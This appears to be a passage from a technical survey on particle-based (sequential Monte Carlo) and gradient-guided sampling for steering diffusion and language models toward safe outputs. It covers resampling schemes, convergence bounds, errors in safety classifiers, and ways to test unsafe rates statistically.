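Ahmadi and colleagues found that systematic resampling raised the number of surviving starting particles on the grade-school problems from 5.2 to 6.2, but coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 16, stayed at 90.8%. This is probably because most of their losses came from very uneven weights. When one particle holds almost all the weight, any scheme that returns equal weights has to fill the population with copies of it.

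Their method, LP-SMC, lets the weights stay unequal. It combines a weight floor with a resampling scheme called Chopthin, which Gandy and Lau introduced in 2016:

1. Raise any weight below $1/N$ of the largest weight to that level.
2. If the effective sample size is still below $N/2$, compute a threshold $a$ from the weights.
3. Keep a particle of weight $w<a$ with probability $w/a$, and set its weight to $a$ if it survives.
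4. Leave particles of moderate weight alone.
5. Split heavy particles into copies of equal weight.

The threshold makes the expected number of particles equal to $N$, and the largest returned weight is at most 5.83 times the smallest. That limit guarantees an effective sample size of at least $N/2$.

For the four cars, the floor is 0.7/4, so it raises each light car's weight from 0.1 to 0.175. The effective sample size rises from 1.9 to 2.6, which is above the threshold of 2, so the sampler doesn't resample and keeps all four cars. With fewer than six particles, the floor always keeps the effective sample size above the threshold, so LP-SMC never resamples.

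Without the floor, chopthin would resample the four cars with $a \approx 0.135$. Each light car would survive with probability 0.1/0.135, or 74%, compared with 34% under independent redrawing. The heavy car would get about 1.8 copies on average instead of 2.8.

The table shows what each part contributed on the grade-school problems with LLaDA-1.5, using the model's own confidence as the score.

| Scheme | Surviving starting particles (of 16) | Distinct outputs | Coverage |
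|---|---|---|---|
| Independent redrawing | 5.2 | 7.8 | 90.8% |
| Independent redrawing, floor | 6.3 | 8.8 | 92.5% |
| Systematic | 6.2 | 8.4 | 90.8% |
| Systematic, floor | 7.6 | 9.5 | 93.6% |
| Chopthin | 7.5 | 9.7 | 92.9% |
| Chopthin, floor (LP-SMC) | 10.0 | 11.3 | 94.2% |

Chopthin without the floor failed on Dream-7B. The average number of surviving starting particles rose only from 1.06 to 1.10, and coverage fell from 78.5% to 77.3%. With the floor, coverage rose to 89.9%. The particle weights were apparently so uneven that the light particles already had almost no chance of surviving when Chopthin was applied.

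LP-SMC raised coverage in all twelve combinations of model, score and benchmark, by 1.8 to 25.6 percentage points, without adding model evaluations at the resampling step. When a separate reward model was used to choose the final answer, accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve, although six of the twelve differences were within the margin of error. Ordinary resampling did better when the answer was chosen by the model's own confidence, because the extra lineages in LP-SMC are those with low model confidence.

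A population scores well on these tests if it contains one good answer. In a safety application the bad answers matter too, and the floor makes them more likely to be chosen. Suppose one of 16 particles has crashed and has a weight of $e^{-5}$, about 0.007, while the others have a weight of 1. The crashed particle should be the final output about 0.04% of the time. The floor raises its weight to 1/16, which increases this to 0.4%, nine times as often. Ahmadi and colleagues give an upper bound of 48% on the total weight that the floor can shift with 16 particles, and measured about a tenth of that in practice. A safety user can avoid the bias by recording the factor by which the floor raised each weight and dividing by it before choosing the output.

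### Introducing the score gradually

Tempering applies only part of the critic's score at first and increases that part over several stages. For example, if eight cars are approaching the stationary truck and one has begun to brake, the critic's full score might give that car 37 times the weight of each of the others. Applying the full score at once gives an effective sample size of 1.4. With five stages, each stage multiplies the braking car's relative weight by about 2.1, and the effective sample size after the first stage is 7.3.

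Tempering doesn't change the final target, so copies of the braking car should still make up about 84% of the population on average. It helps because the copies can diverge between stages and other cars get a chance to brake on their own. If nothing random happens between stages, tempering helps very little. It also delays selection, so the full score has to apply while the cars can still stop.

When Shekhar and colleagues raised the final strength from 1 to 15 on CIFAR-10, the number of lineages per step fell from about 1,500 to 1,000 and FID worsened from about 0.40 to 1.65. At a strength of 4, systematic resampling was no better than independent redrawing at the original strength. This test changed the target, so it shows how much a strong penalty reduces diversity and worsens FID, but not how much of that loss a gradual schedule would prevent.

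### Moving the copies apart

A rejuvenation move changes each particle slightly after resampling while preserving the intermediate target distribution. For a diffusion model, the move proposes a small random change, using the network's estimate of which direction makes the noisy image more probable. It then accepts or rejects the change with a probability chosen to preserve the target. Copies of the same particle receive different changes, so they begin to separate.

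*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* tested three rounds of these rejuvenation moves after every resampling, on a two-dimensional mixture of seven normal distributions. The task was to estimate the probability of an event that occurs about 14 times in a million. The version with the moves had the smallest relative error at every population size and made only 1.6% more network calls. The moves had to be switched off for the last part of denoising, because the acceptance rule relies on a property that learned networks often lack at low noise. Copies made during that last part therefore stay close together.

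Small moves also can't take a particle from one safe route to a distant one. The rewriting step of Cheng and colleagues is a larger move, and in principle a sampler could apply it to half-finished texts after resampling. The equivalent for a car would be to rewind the simulation a second or two and generate that part again, which requires extra simulator steps for every particle.

For image models without randomness, the noise-rejuvenation paper uses a simpler move that gives up the exact target. At time $t$, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image, it estimates the finished image $\hat z_1$, draws new noise $\tilde z_0$, and replaces the particle with

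$$\tilde z_t=(1-t)\,\tilde z_0+t\,\hat z_1$$

Early copies therefore change a lot, while late ones barely change. On Stable Diffusion 3, this raised the GenEval score to 0.748, compared with 0.718 for the unmodified model.

### Doing without a population

He and colleagues' method CREPE is based on replica exchange, which keeps one sample at each of many noise levels. In every round, the method proposes swaps between neighbouring levels by denoising the noisier sample to the lower level and adding noise to the cleaner one to bring it to the higher level. It accepts each swap with a probability that keeps every level at its own target distribution. New noise enters at the noisiest level, and each round produces one sample at the cleanest. Samples come sequentially rather than in parallel, and no resampling step duplicates them.

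CREPE needs the same number of network evaluations as sequential Monte Carlo when it runs as many rounds as sequential Monte Carlo has particles. But its early samples don't yet follow the target distribution, so it is poorly suited to small budgets. The FID figures below are for 64×64 ImageNet images and include those early samples.

| Samples | Sequential Monte Carlo | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.85 | 1.92 |
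| 32 | 1.84 | 1.88 |
| 128 | 1.89 | 1.86 |
| 512 | 1.96 | 1.79 |

CREPE did worse on some measures. On the largest of three molecules, its samples covered the possible shapes better, but their energies were further from the reference, with an error of 0.40 compared with 0.09. He et al. suspect that repeated rounds amplify the pretrained model's errors. In one text setting, CREPE also produced the requested sentiment less often. Each sample develops from the previous ones, so a bad sample can affect many later ones, whereas a failure in one separate particle run doesn't affect the others.

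Learnable Chernoff Baselines, by Madhow and colleagues, also avoids using a population of particles. Its sampler draws one next step from the generator and accepts it with probability $\min(1, e^{\hat v-B})$, where $\hat v$ is the critic's score for that step and $B$ is a learned estimate of the highest score a next step is likely to get from the current state. If it rejects the step, it draws another. A single bound for all states would also work, but the sampler would then reject far more steps in states where the likely next steps score low.

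On the three-sentence stories, this method raised the average reward from 0.77 to 0.92 and used 1.6 times as many model calls as ordinary generation. Best-of-two reached 0.89 with twice as many calls as ordinary generation, and exact rejection with a fixed bound reached 0.92 with 12.6 times as many. The outputs are independent, so they can't share ancestry. However, the method doesn't correct the critic's errors later, so they pass straight into the outputs. As with SVDD, a sample that has reached a dead end stays there.

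### Plotting unsafe rate against diversity

One measurement of diversity and unsafe rate per method is rarely enough to show which method is better, because changing one setting in most samplers can reduce both. A plot with diversity on the horizontal axis and the unsafe rate on the vertical axis shows this tradeoff. The vertical axis needs a logarithmic scale if the unsafe rate covers several orders of magnitude.

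Every point on the plot should represent the same amount of computation per scene or prompt. Running time is the fairest measure of this because it includes the critic, the simulator and any rejected attempts. Varying each method's resampling threshold, penalty or split between particles and candidates produces a curve instead of a single point. The plot should also include the unmodified generator, rejection sampling and best-of-N.

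Counts of distinct outputs grow with the number of outputs, so a comparison should use the same number from each method. With a budget of 40 simulated trajectories per scene, the generator produces 40 outputs, one population of 40 produces 40 related outputs, and eight populations of five produce eight independent outputs if the user keeps one from each. The comparison should therefore draw eight outputs at random from each method. If the application uses only one output per run, the diversity should come from separate runs.

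Diversity should be measured within each scene and only among safe outputs. Averaging over scenes first would hide the fact that a sampler always picks the same manoeuvre in a given scene, and including unsafe outputs would raise the diversity score of a generator that crashes in many different ways. Error bars should treat each run as one observation, because particles with common ancestors tend to fail together.

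On such a plot, rejection sampling with a large budget shows how much variety the target allows. If a particle sampler produces less variety, rerunning it with the same critic and a different resampling scheme shows how much of the difference comes from copying particles.

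## Checking for a wrong critic, a wrong safety label or too few particles

A sampler can return unsafe outputs because its critic misjudges partial samples, the safety label is wrong, or it has too few particles. Adding particles can compensate for a poor critic but not for a wrong label.

### What happens as particles increase

Wu and colleagues prove in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (2023) that a particle sampler becomes arbitrarily accurate as the number of particles grows. The proof requires the last intermediate target to use the true safety factor, which the correction ensures. It also requires the critic's first score and the ratios between its successive scores to be positive and bounded. According to *BridgeTwist* (2026), a bounded score with a positive minimum meets this second requirement. With a single penalty of 5, the safety factor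 never falls below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007. With a hard condition, a crash scores zero, so there is no positive minimum. The sampler can still converge, but only if the critic gives a positive score to every partial sample that could end safely.

A particle with a positive score may still be lost if the score is too low and the population is small. Suppose ten particles are equally safe, but the critic scores one of them 0.01 and the others 1. After ten independent draws, the underrated particle has about a 1% chance of surviving. If it does survive, the correction gives it a hundred times the weight of each of the others, or 92% of the total. It should be the final output in 10% of runs but is in only 1%.

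If a tenth of the particles take the underrated path, that path's share of outputs rises to about 5% with 100 particles and 9% with 1,000. Even with 1,000, a third of runs lose the path altogether.

### How many particles a guarantee requires

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the error for a given number of particles. Their sampler draws each next step from the generator and resamples every time. After $H$ steps with $N$ particles, the distance between its output distribution and the target is at most

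$$d_{TV}\le\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}\Big(H+\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\sqrt{\chi^2_h}\Big)$$

where $C$ is the largest factor by which ideal guidance would raise the probability of any next step. The term $\chi^2_h$ measures the critic's error at step $h$ and is zero for a perfect critic. With 30 steps, $C=2$ and a perfect critic, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 takes 180,000 particles.

The bound is a worst case, so in practice far fewer particles may be enough. But Golowich and colleagues also show that even with a perfect critic, the method can need a number of particles that grows with the square root of the number of steps. This happens because the method draws steps from the generator and then resamples. If it used a perfect critic to choose each step, one particle would already follow the target. They propose accepting or rejecting individual steps based on their scores until the population is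 full.

A variant of the bound still applies when the critic is badly wrong about a few outputs. It adds up, over the steps, the share of the target that the critic underrates by more than some factor $M$. The number of particles needed for the rest grows with $M$. A user can therefore either give up the badly underrated paths or use enough particles to recover them.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the critic's error one step at a time. They compare each score with the average score after the generator takes one more step. If the two never differ by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, and no single step changes the score by more than a factor of $L$, a distance of at most $\delta$ is guaranteed by

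$$N\ge\frac{L^6\,T\,(1+\varepsilon)^{6(T-1)}}{2\delta}$$

For 30 steps, $L=1.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, this gives about 9,700 particles when $\varepsilon$ is 1% and 27 billion when it is 10%. Zhu and Lu also prove that, in the worst case, any such method needs computation that grows at least as fast as $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$. That factor is 6.7 for 30 steps and a 10% error, so the number of particles actually needed could be far below 27 billion. Both results imply that the error per step has to shrink as outputs get longer.

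These bounds cover how closely the sampler follows its target, but not how useful its outputs are. When Golowich and colleagues steered a language model towards the distribution it would follow under another prompt, the critic's error predicted the sampling error well. On mathematics problems, however, critics with larger measured errors often led to higher accuracy. A safety test should therefore measure directly how often outputs are unsafe, even if the sampler appears to follow its target closely.

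### When more steps need more particles

Guiding at more steps makes each step easier but can require a larger population. *Stein Guidance without Gradients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple example based on Brownian motion. Each particle starts at zero and takes $n$ small random steps. The step size shrinks as $n$ grows, so the endpoint has the same normal distribution before weighting for every $n$. The reward is $1+c\sin x$, where $x$ is the endpoint and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

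The sampler resamples after every step by drawing particles independently, even while all weights are equal. The critic gives every particle the same score until near the end, when its scores begin to reflect the reward. With $n$ steps and $N$ particles, where $2 \le n \le N$, the distance between the distribution of one output and the target is within constant factors of $n/N$. Doubling the number of steps therefore requires about twice as many particles to keep the distance fixed.

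The error comes from resampling noise. As more particles share ancestors, their average position wanders. Suppose all the particles end up in a high-reward region in half the runs and in a low-reward region in the other half. To match the target distribution, more of the outputs should come from the high-reward runs. But the sampler scales the weights to sum to one within each run and returns one output from each, so both kinds of run count equally.

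The example is more artificial than it appears from the headline result. The constants in the proof keep the critic off until less than 0.04% of the path remains, so with up to 2,700 steps, only the final selection uses the reward and all the earlier resampling is pointless. A sampler that resampled only when the effective sample size fell would skip that earlier resampling and avoid the growth in this example. The upper and lower constants are also far apart. With $c=0.5$ and as many steps as particles, the proof guarantees an error of only about 0.00016.

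Even so, the result is a good reason not to resample automatically at every step. The driving tests of Lioutas and colleagues resampled at every step for 30 steps with only five particles, which is outside the range the theorem covers.

### Correcting whole paths

Zhu and colleagues propose Stein Guidance, which generates complete paths independently and corrects them at the end. At each step it draws $K$ candidates, scores them, and picks one with probability proportional to its score. With $K=2$, the candidates are mirror images on either side of the expected next position. If the score rises by 0.1 in one direction and falls by 0.1 in the other, the average score stays the same whichever direction was drawn, which keeps the path weights even.

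The weight $R$ of a finished path is the product of its step weights, each equal to the average candidate score divided by the parent's score, as in nested sampling. The sampler then generates a fresh path with weight $R'$ and switches to it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{R'}{R}\right)$$

This is a Metropolis–Hastings correction. Repeating it moves the output towards the target, and the paths share no ancestor except their common starting point. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error falls faster than any fixed power of the number of repetitions, with constants that don't grow with the number of guided steps.

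The proof requires Gaussian steps, a fixed starting point, and scores that stay between two positive limits and have bounded curvature. A collision penalty that jumps at contact violates the curvature condition, and text generation doesn't have Gaussian steps. The constants can also grow with the dimension of the problem.

In a test on a simulated hopping robot, Zhu and colleagues steered a diffusion policy towards actions that a critic scored highly. They measured the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the sampled scores and that of a numerical reference for the target. For the strongest steering, this gap was 0.404 before the correction and 0.113 after it, using 32 complete paths for each output. With 32 particles, the method of Singhal and colleagues had a gap of 0.182. Stein Guidance scored two candidates per path at each step, so it used more critic scores than a population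 of 32 particles would. The test didn't include a safety label.

### Errors in the safety label

Suppose 5% of a generator's outputs are unsafe and the classifier misses a tenth of them. Perfect conditioning on the classifier's label removes the other nine tenths and leaves about 0.5% unsafe. More generally, if a fraction $p$ of outputs is unsafe and the classifier misses a fraction $m$ of those, the unsafe rate after conditioning is

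$$\frac{pm}{1-p+pm}$$

assuming the classifier never rejects a safe output. The result gets much worse as the generator becomes less safe. For a jailbreak prompt that makes 90% of replies harmful, the same classifier leaves 47% harmful. An infinite population with an ideal critic would have exactly this rate.

A graded score can do more damage than a yes-or-no label, because selection then favours whatever the classifier overrates. Suppose one output in a thousand is unsafe but the classifier rates it exceptionally safe, and the exponentiated score gives it 148 times the weight of an ordinary output. It then makes up 13% of the target distribution, and adding particles brings the sampler closer to that 13%. If a method always returns the highest-scoring output, the chance of returning this one keeps rising with the number of samples, from about 1% with 10 to 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.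 With a yes-or-no label, a missed unsafe output gets no more weight than any other accepted output.

Models trained against a score show this kind of exploitation directly. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained image generators to score highly on automated tests. Models rewarded for including the right objects began to leave out backgrounds, and models rewarded for matching human preferences kept repeating certain styles and colours. A penalty for moving away from the original model slowed this, but models that reached similar rewards showed similar faults. Adding a second reward reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

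Particle selection doesn't change the generator, so it may exploit a classifier less than long training does. Best-of-10, for instance, can make any output at most ten times as common. Repeated resampling can exceed that limit because each round can multiply a path's frequency again.

To detect exploitation, a user needs a judge that was not used to train the critic, select particles or choose settings. It should also differ in kind from the first classifier, because two classifiers trained on the same labels may make the same mistakes. Adding the judge to the selection score may reduce harm, but the user then needs another judge to measure the result.

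The judge's miss rate should be measured on outputs that the sampler returned, because a rate measured on ordinary outputs may not hold after selection. People can label a random sample of the returned outputs. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs, the measured unsafe rate will be about 1% even for a perfectly safe sampler, so people need to review the flagged outputs before claiming an unsafe rate of 0.1%.

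### Bounding the distance to the target

The bounds on the normalising constant $Z$ from the toxic-story test also provide a check on a safety sampler. The estimate $\hat Z$ is correct on average with any critic that never excludes a possible safe path, but its variation between runs separates the two bounds.

Suppose $Z=1$ and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Its average is correct, but the average of its logarithm is about −0.14, which is below $\log Z = 0$. This average logarithm is the lower bound, and estimating it requires only ordinary runs.

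For the upper bound, Zhao and colleagues keep an exact sample in the population, which multiplies the probability of each possible run by $\hat Z/Z$. In the example, the estimate is then 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1.5 three quarters of the time, so its logarithm averages 0.13. The true value of $\ln Z$ is 0, which lies between the two averages.

A small gap means the sampler is accurate, because the distance from $\ln Z$ to each average equals a KL divergence between the two ways of generating the whole population. The divergence for the single returned output can't be larger than this.

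In safety work, an exact sample is often easy to get, because rejection sampling is quick when the generator is usually safe. With a finite penalty, the user accepts each output with probability $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the output's total penalty, written as a negative number. Each run for the upper bound should start from a fresh exact sample. When almost every output is unsafe, exact samples may take too much computation, and then only the lower bound is available. If that bound keeps rising with more particles, the population was too small. If it stops rising, the sampler may have converged or may be missing the same safe paths every time.

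Even if the bounds differ by only 0.02 nats, the smaller of the two divergences can be as large as 0.01, which allows the probability of an event to be off by up to 7 percentage points. The bounds therefore can't support a claim that the unsafe rate is below 0.1%. They are also computed using the safety label, so they can't show whether the label is wrong. With a hard condition, a single run in which every particle fails gives $\hat Z=0$ and makes the lower bound minus infinity. A moderate finite penalty avoids this.

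An even simpler test works when the generator is usually safe. With a hard condition, the average of $\hat Z$ over many runs should match the share of safe outputs when the generator runs alone. A clear mismatch suggests a mistake in the weights, such as the missing parent score that *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* found in an earlier algorithm.

### Checking the critic with rollouts

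The ideal critic predicts the average safety factor over the unchanged generator's continuations of a partial sample. To check a critic directly, the user saves partial samples from the sampler's runs, continues each one many times with the generator alone, and compares the average safety factor with the critic's prediction. For a hard condition, 90% of the continuations from partial samples that the critic scores 0.9 should end safely.

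The saved samples should include particles that resampling dropped, because checking only the survivors would miss the critic's most harmful underestimates. For the underrated particle with a score of 0.01, twenty continuations would be enough to reveal the mistake if most of them ended safely. Detecting smaller errors takes more continuations. With 100 continuations and a true probability of 0.9 that each ends safely, the measured share of safe endings has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

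The comparison should cover each stage of generation separately and look at differences within a scene or prompt, since only those affect selection.

Another check compares the critic's score with its average score one generator step later. Zhu and Lu use the difference between the two as their error. This check takes less compute because it needs no complete continuations, but a critic can be consistent from step to step and still be wrong. For example, a critic that always predicts safety passes at every step until an accident happens. At least some rollouts should therefore run to the end.

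### Repeating with more particles

If the critic is imperfect but the weights and label are correct, results should converge as the number of particles grows. When the error is proportional to $1/N$, as in the Brownian example, doubling the number of particles halves the error. An unsafe rate of 1.2% with 10 particles and 0.8% with 20 would then suggest a limit of about 0.4%. The $1/N$ relationship may not hold for very small numbers of particles, so a run with a third number of particles is useful for checking it.

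Similar results at two population sizes don't prove that the sampler has converged. In the earlier example, increasing the population from 10 to 20 particles raises the underrated path's share of outputs from 1.0% to about 1.9%, but the correct share is 10%. Reliably detecting that change takes about 3,000 runs at each size.

Changing the critic can reveal the problem sooner. The correction makes the target independent of the critic, so samplers with two different critics should give matching results once each has enough particles. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, at least one sampler has too few particles or a mistake in its weights.

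### Counting independent runs

Suppose a test of $n$ independent runs finds no unsafe outputs. The 95% upper limit on the unsafe rate $u$ is the value at which such a result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-u)^n=0.05,\qquad u\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,700 runs with one failure. Four failures in 500 runs, or 0.8%, would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.8%.

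Each run counts as one observation, however many particles it has. If 300 runs produce ten outputs each, and the ten outputs in a run always share the same outcome, the test has 300 independent observations. Its upper limit is 1%, although it includes 3,000 outputs.

Repeated runs from the same few scenes or prompts can also miss failures that occur only in other scenes. Suppose the sampler always fails in 1% of scenes and never in the rest. A test with 100 runs in each of 30 random scenes has a 74% chance of including none of the bad scenes, and would then find no failures in 3,000 runs. A test with one run in each of 3,000 random scenes would find about 30. The test scenes should reflect the conditions in which people will use the system and exclude any scenes used to tune the penalty or the critic. Where the environment is random, each test must carry out the chosen actions with fresh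 randomness, because the plan may have been safe during selection only by luck.

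## Choosing between particle selection and gradient guidance

A critic can also steer a diffusion model without a population of particles. Gradient guidance shifts every denoising step in the direction that raises the critic's score fastest. This moves the sample itself towards safety, whereas resampling copies samples that the critic already rates as safer.

### The exact correction

The earlier formula for partial outputs also holds for a noisy sample $x_t$. Its probability under the target is the generator's probability times $e^{V^*(x_t)}$, divided by $Z$. Taking logs and differentiating with respect to $x_t$ gives

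$$\nabla\ln\sigma(x_t)=\nabla\ln p_0(x_t)+\nabla V^*(x_t)$$

The constant $Z$ drops out. The denoising network already estimates the first term on the right, so guidance only has to add the gradient of the ideal critic. A guided step draws

$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(x_t)+s_t^2\,\nabla V(x_t),\; s_t^2 I\big)$$

where $\mu(x_t)$ and $s_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the generator's own step, and $V$ is the critic in use. With the ideal critic and small enough steps, a single guided sample follows the target and selection has nothing left to do.

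For a hard condition, $V^*$ is the log-probability that the final sample is safe. *Don't be so negative! Score-based Generative Modeling with Oracle-assisted Guidance* (Naderiparizi, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2023) proves that an ideal classifier of noisy samples supplies exactly the missing gradient in this case.

### When values above 1 are unsafe

Suppose a generator draws one number from a standard normal distribution, and any value above 1 is unsafe, so about 16% of its outputs are unsafe. The safety label gives no direction to move in because it is constant on each side of 1. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at 1, where it doesn't exist.

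Now add noise with a standard deviation of 1. Many finished values could lie behind a noisy value $x_t$, and they follow a normal distribution with mean $x_t/2$ and variance 1/2. The probability of ending safe is therefore

$$e^{V^*(x_t)}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-x_t/2}{\sqrt{1/2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This function slopes smoothly, so it has a useful gradient.

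| Noisy value | Chance of ending safe | Generator's own gradient | Added gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 50% | −1 | −0.56 |
| 4 | 8% | −2 | −1.32 |

Gradient guidance barely moves a sample at 0 but pushes one at 4 strongly downwards. Particle selection weights particles by the chances themselves, so a particle at 0 gets about 12 times the weight of one at 4.

A critic can have nearly correct values and badly wrong gradients. If its log score is off by $0.01\sin(100x)$, the relative weight of two particles changes by at most about 2%, but the gradient changes by up to 1, which is more than the correct gradient at $x = 2$. A critic that passes the rollout test from the previous section may therefore be unsuitable for gradient guidance.

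### Approximating the gradient

Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), a widely used method, applies an existing score to the predicted finished sample and differentiates the result with respect to $x_t$. It needs no trained critic, but the score can be wrong because the sample is only a prediction. DPS also needs a smooth score. In the example, the predicted sample is $x_t/2$, so the hard label changes at $x_t=2$ and its gradient is still zero on both sides.

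A trained critic can avoid both problems if it predicts the log-mean-exp of the final reward. Liang and colleagues guide image generation with a critic that predicts the average final reward instead. With a penalty of 5 in the one-dimensional example, the gradient of the average reward is −1.41 at 2 and −0.52 at 4, while the correct values are −0.56 and −1.21. The average-reward critic therefore pushes too hard on the borderline sample at 2 and too weakly on the sample at 4, which will almost certainly end unsafe, so rescaling the gradient can't fix both errors.

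Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, obtain a gradient without differentiating the reward. Their method, LiDAR, quickly generates $n$ rough finished samples $\hat x_0^i$ and scores them. It then uses

$$\nabla V(x_t)\approx\frac{1}{\tau_t^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i^r-w_i)\,\hat x_0^i$$

where $\tau_t$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The weight $w_i$ measures how well rough sample $i$ explains the current noisy one, and $w_i^r$ is the same weight after multiplying by the exponentiated reward. Each set of weights sums to one.

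Suppose one rough sample is at 0 and safe, another is at 2 and unsafe, and the noisy sample is at 1 with a noise level of 1. Both $w_i$ are 0.5. With a penalty of 5, the $w_i^r$ are 0.993 and 0.007, so the gradient is about −0.99, which points toward the safe sample even though the label is hard.

LiDAR's gradient guidance works only if the rough samples include both safe and unsafe outcomes, because the gradient is zero when they all have the same reward. If 2.5% of outcomes are unsafe, fifty rough samples have about a 28% chance of including no unsafe ones. Kim, Shin and colleagues tested LiDAR on human preferences and prompt matching, where scores vary from one sample to the next, so their results don't show how it handles rare accidents.

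### Guiding traffic scenes with labelled infractions

Naderiparizi and colleagues applied guidance directly to unsafe outcomes. Their generator places cars on a road map, and a scene counts as an infraction if two cars overlap or a car is off the road. Their method, Gen-neG, samples scenes from the generator, labels them and trains a classifier on equal numbers of good and bad examples, reweighting the loss to restore the true proportions.

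Without that reweighting, the classifier would overestimate the risk. When 29.3% of scenes are bad, a classifier trained on balanced data would estimate a true risk of 10% as about 21%. In a two-dimensional test, omitting the reweighting cut infractions to about 0.03% but pushed samples away from the edges of the permitted area, where the real data was as dense as elsewhere.

| Version | Infractions | Likelihood score (higher is better) |
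|---|---|---|
| Unguided generator | 29.3% | −27.5 |
| One classifier, judging each car | 17.2% | −27.7 |
| The same without reweighting | 15.2% | −28.0 |
| Classifiers from several rounds, stacked | 12.2% | −28.0 |
| Stacked version distilled into a new generator | 5.6% | −27.0 |

Guidance slightly lowered the likelihood score, which measures how well the model accounts for real scenes it wasn't trained on. The 5.6% result comes from distillation, which trains a new generator to imitate the guided one, so it doesn't show the effect of steering an unchanged model.

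The study has no particle baseline. If every map carried the same risk, redrawing bad scenes would remove all labelled infractions with an average of 1.4 tries per scene. Naderiparizi and colleagues object that a real-time system may not have time to redraw and would have to draw many samples in parallel. It would need 17 samples at an infraction rate of 29.3%, or 8 at 5.6%, to keep the chance that all are bad below one in a billion. A safer generator still benefits from a final check, but needs less computation for it.

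### What each approach can reach

Selection can only copy what the generator proposes. Suppose every value above −3 were unsafe in the one-dimensional example. Only 0.13% of the generator's outputs would be safe, and a set of fifty finished outputs would include a safe one about 6.5% of the time. With gradient guidance, a sample at a noisy value of 0 would start moving towards the safe region immediately, because the ideal critic's gradient there is about −3.2.

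Resampling during generation reduces this disadvantage because each round continues from the best particles of the previous one. Singhal and colleagues used eight particles and no gradients to raise the toxic share of a text diffusion model's output from 0.3% to 64.7%. But the method still depends on sampling better options by chance.

*Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Gleich and Schmidler, 2026) uses both kinds of proposal. On CIFAR-10, the plain generator's steps were enough to produce a requested class with 16 particles. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and the plain generator almost never proposed the requested one, so the method needed gradient-guided steps.

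A gradient shows only which small change improves the score, so following it can leave a sample stuck at a poor result that no small change improves. In the robot tests, gradients alone did little to prevent collisions with the V-shaped obstacle, and adding particle selection helped much more.

### Unrealistic samples and identical copies

Strong gradients can produce samples that score highly with the critic but no longer look real. Kim, Shin and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward, a model of human preferences. They compared LiDAR with two gradient methods, Universal Guidance, which differentiates the score of the predicted image, and the newer DATE, which also adjusts the encoded prompt. Times are for four images.

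| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.001 | 0.426 | 7.1 s | 8.9 GiB |
| Universal Guidance | 0.326 | 0.355 | 58.4 s | 28.2 GiB |
| DATE | 0.364 | 0.438 | 32.9 s | 24.7 GiB |
| LiDAR | 0.384 | 0.478 | 13.4 s | 8.9 GiB |

Universal Guidance raised the score it used for guidance but made the images match their prompts less well. A safety critic could similarly lower the predicted risk while making the images worse. Measuring realism separately would reveal this.

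Selection keeps each step within what the generator would plausibly produce, but it can fill the population with copies of the same particles. Kim, Shin and colleagues found that four particles typically ended as nearly identical images. Gradient-guided samples don't interact and so share no ancestors, which makes guidance more convenient for a service that shows users several options, although separate particle runs would also work.

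### Differentiable scores, text and computation

Gradient guidance needs a score that is differentiable with respect to the noisy sample. The usual methods run the sample through the denoising network, the image decoder and the scoring model, then backpropagate through all three, which accounts for most of the extra time and memory in the table. Selection needs only the score's value, so it also works with a collision checker or a classifier that can only be queried through an interface.

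Gradient guidance is also harder to apply to text, because tokens are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. SSD-LM, one of the text models that Singhal and colleagues steered, avoids this problem by representing tokens as continuous numbers during generation. Most language models don't, so particle selection is the more natural choice for them.

LiDAR has a version for discrete outputs. In a test that rewarded small molecules for having more rings of atoms, using 1,024 rough samples raised the average number of rings from 1.75 to 3.39. But this version adjusts each token separately, as if the tokens were independent. That could be a serious weakness for safety, because a sentence can be harmful even when each of its words is harmless.

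Generating four particles takes about four times as much computation as generating one sample, but the particles can run in parallel. A gradient-guided sample needs only one trajectory, but each step takes longer, so neither approach is always faster.

### Gradients propose, weights correct

The two approaches fit together, because sequential Monte Carlo can use guided steps as its proposal and correct for them in the weights. *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* introduced the best-known version, the twisted diffusion sampler (TDS). Its weight for one step is

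$$w_{t-1}=\frac{\psi_{t-1}(x_{t-1})}{\psi_t(x_t)}\cdot\frac{p_0(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)},\qquad \psi_t(x_t)=e^{r(\hat x_0(x_t))}$$

Here $q$ is the guided step, $p_0$ the generator's step and $\hat x_0(x_t)$ the predicted finished sample. The first ratio increases a sample's weight if its estimated safety has improved. The second corrects for sampling from the guided step instead of the generator's. At the last step, $\psi_0$ is the true safety factor, so errors in the gradient don't change the final target distribution.

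Suppose the critic is ideal and a particle in the one-dimensional example is at 2. The next step reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.75. The generator's step has a mean of 1.75, and the gradient shifts that mean to 1.63.

- If the particle lands at 1.5, its chance of ending safe rises from 50% to 59%, a factor of 1.17. The guided step was more likely than the generator's to land there, which contributes a factor of 0.90. The weight is about 1.05.
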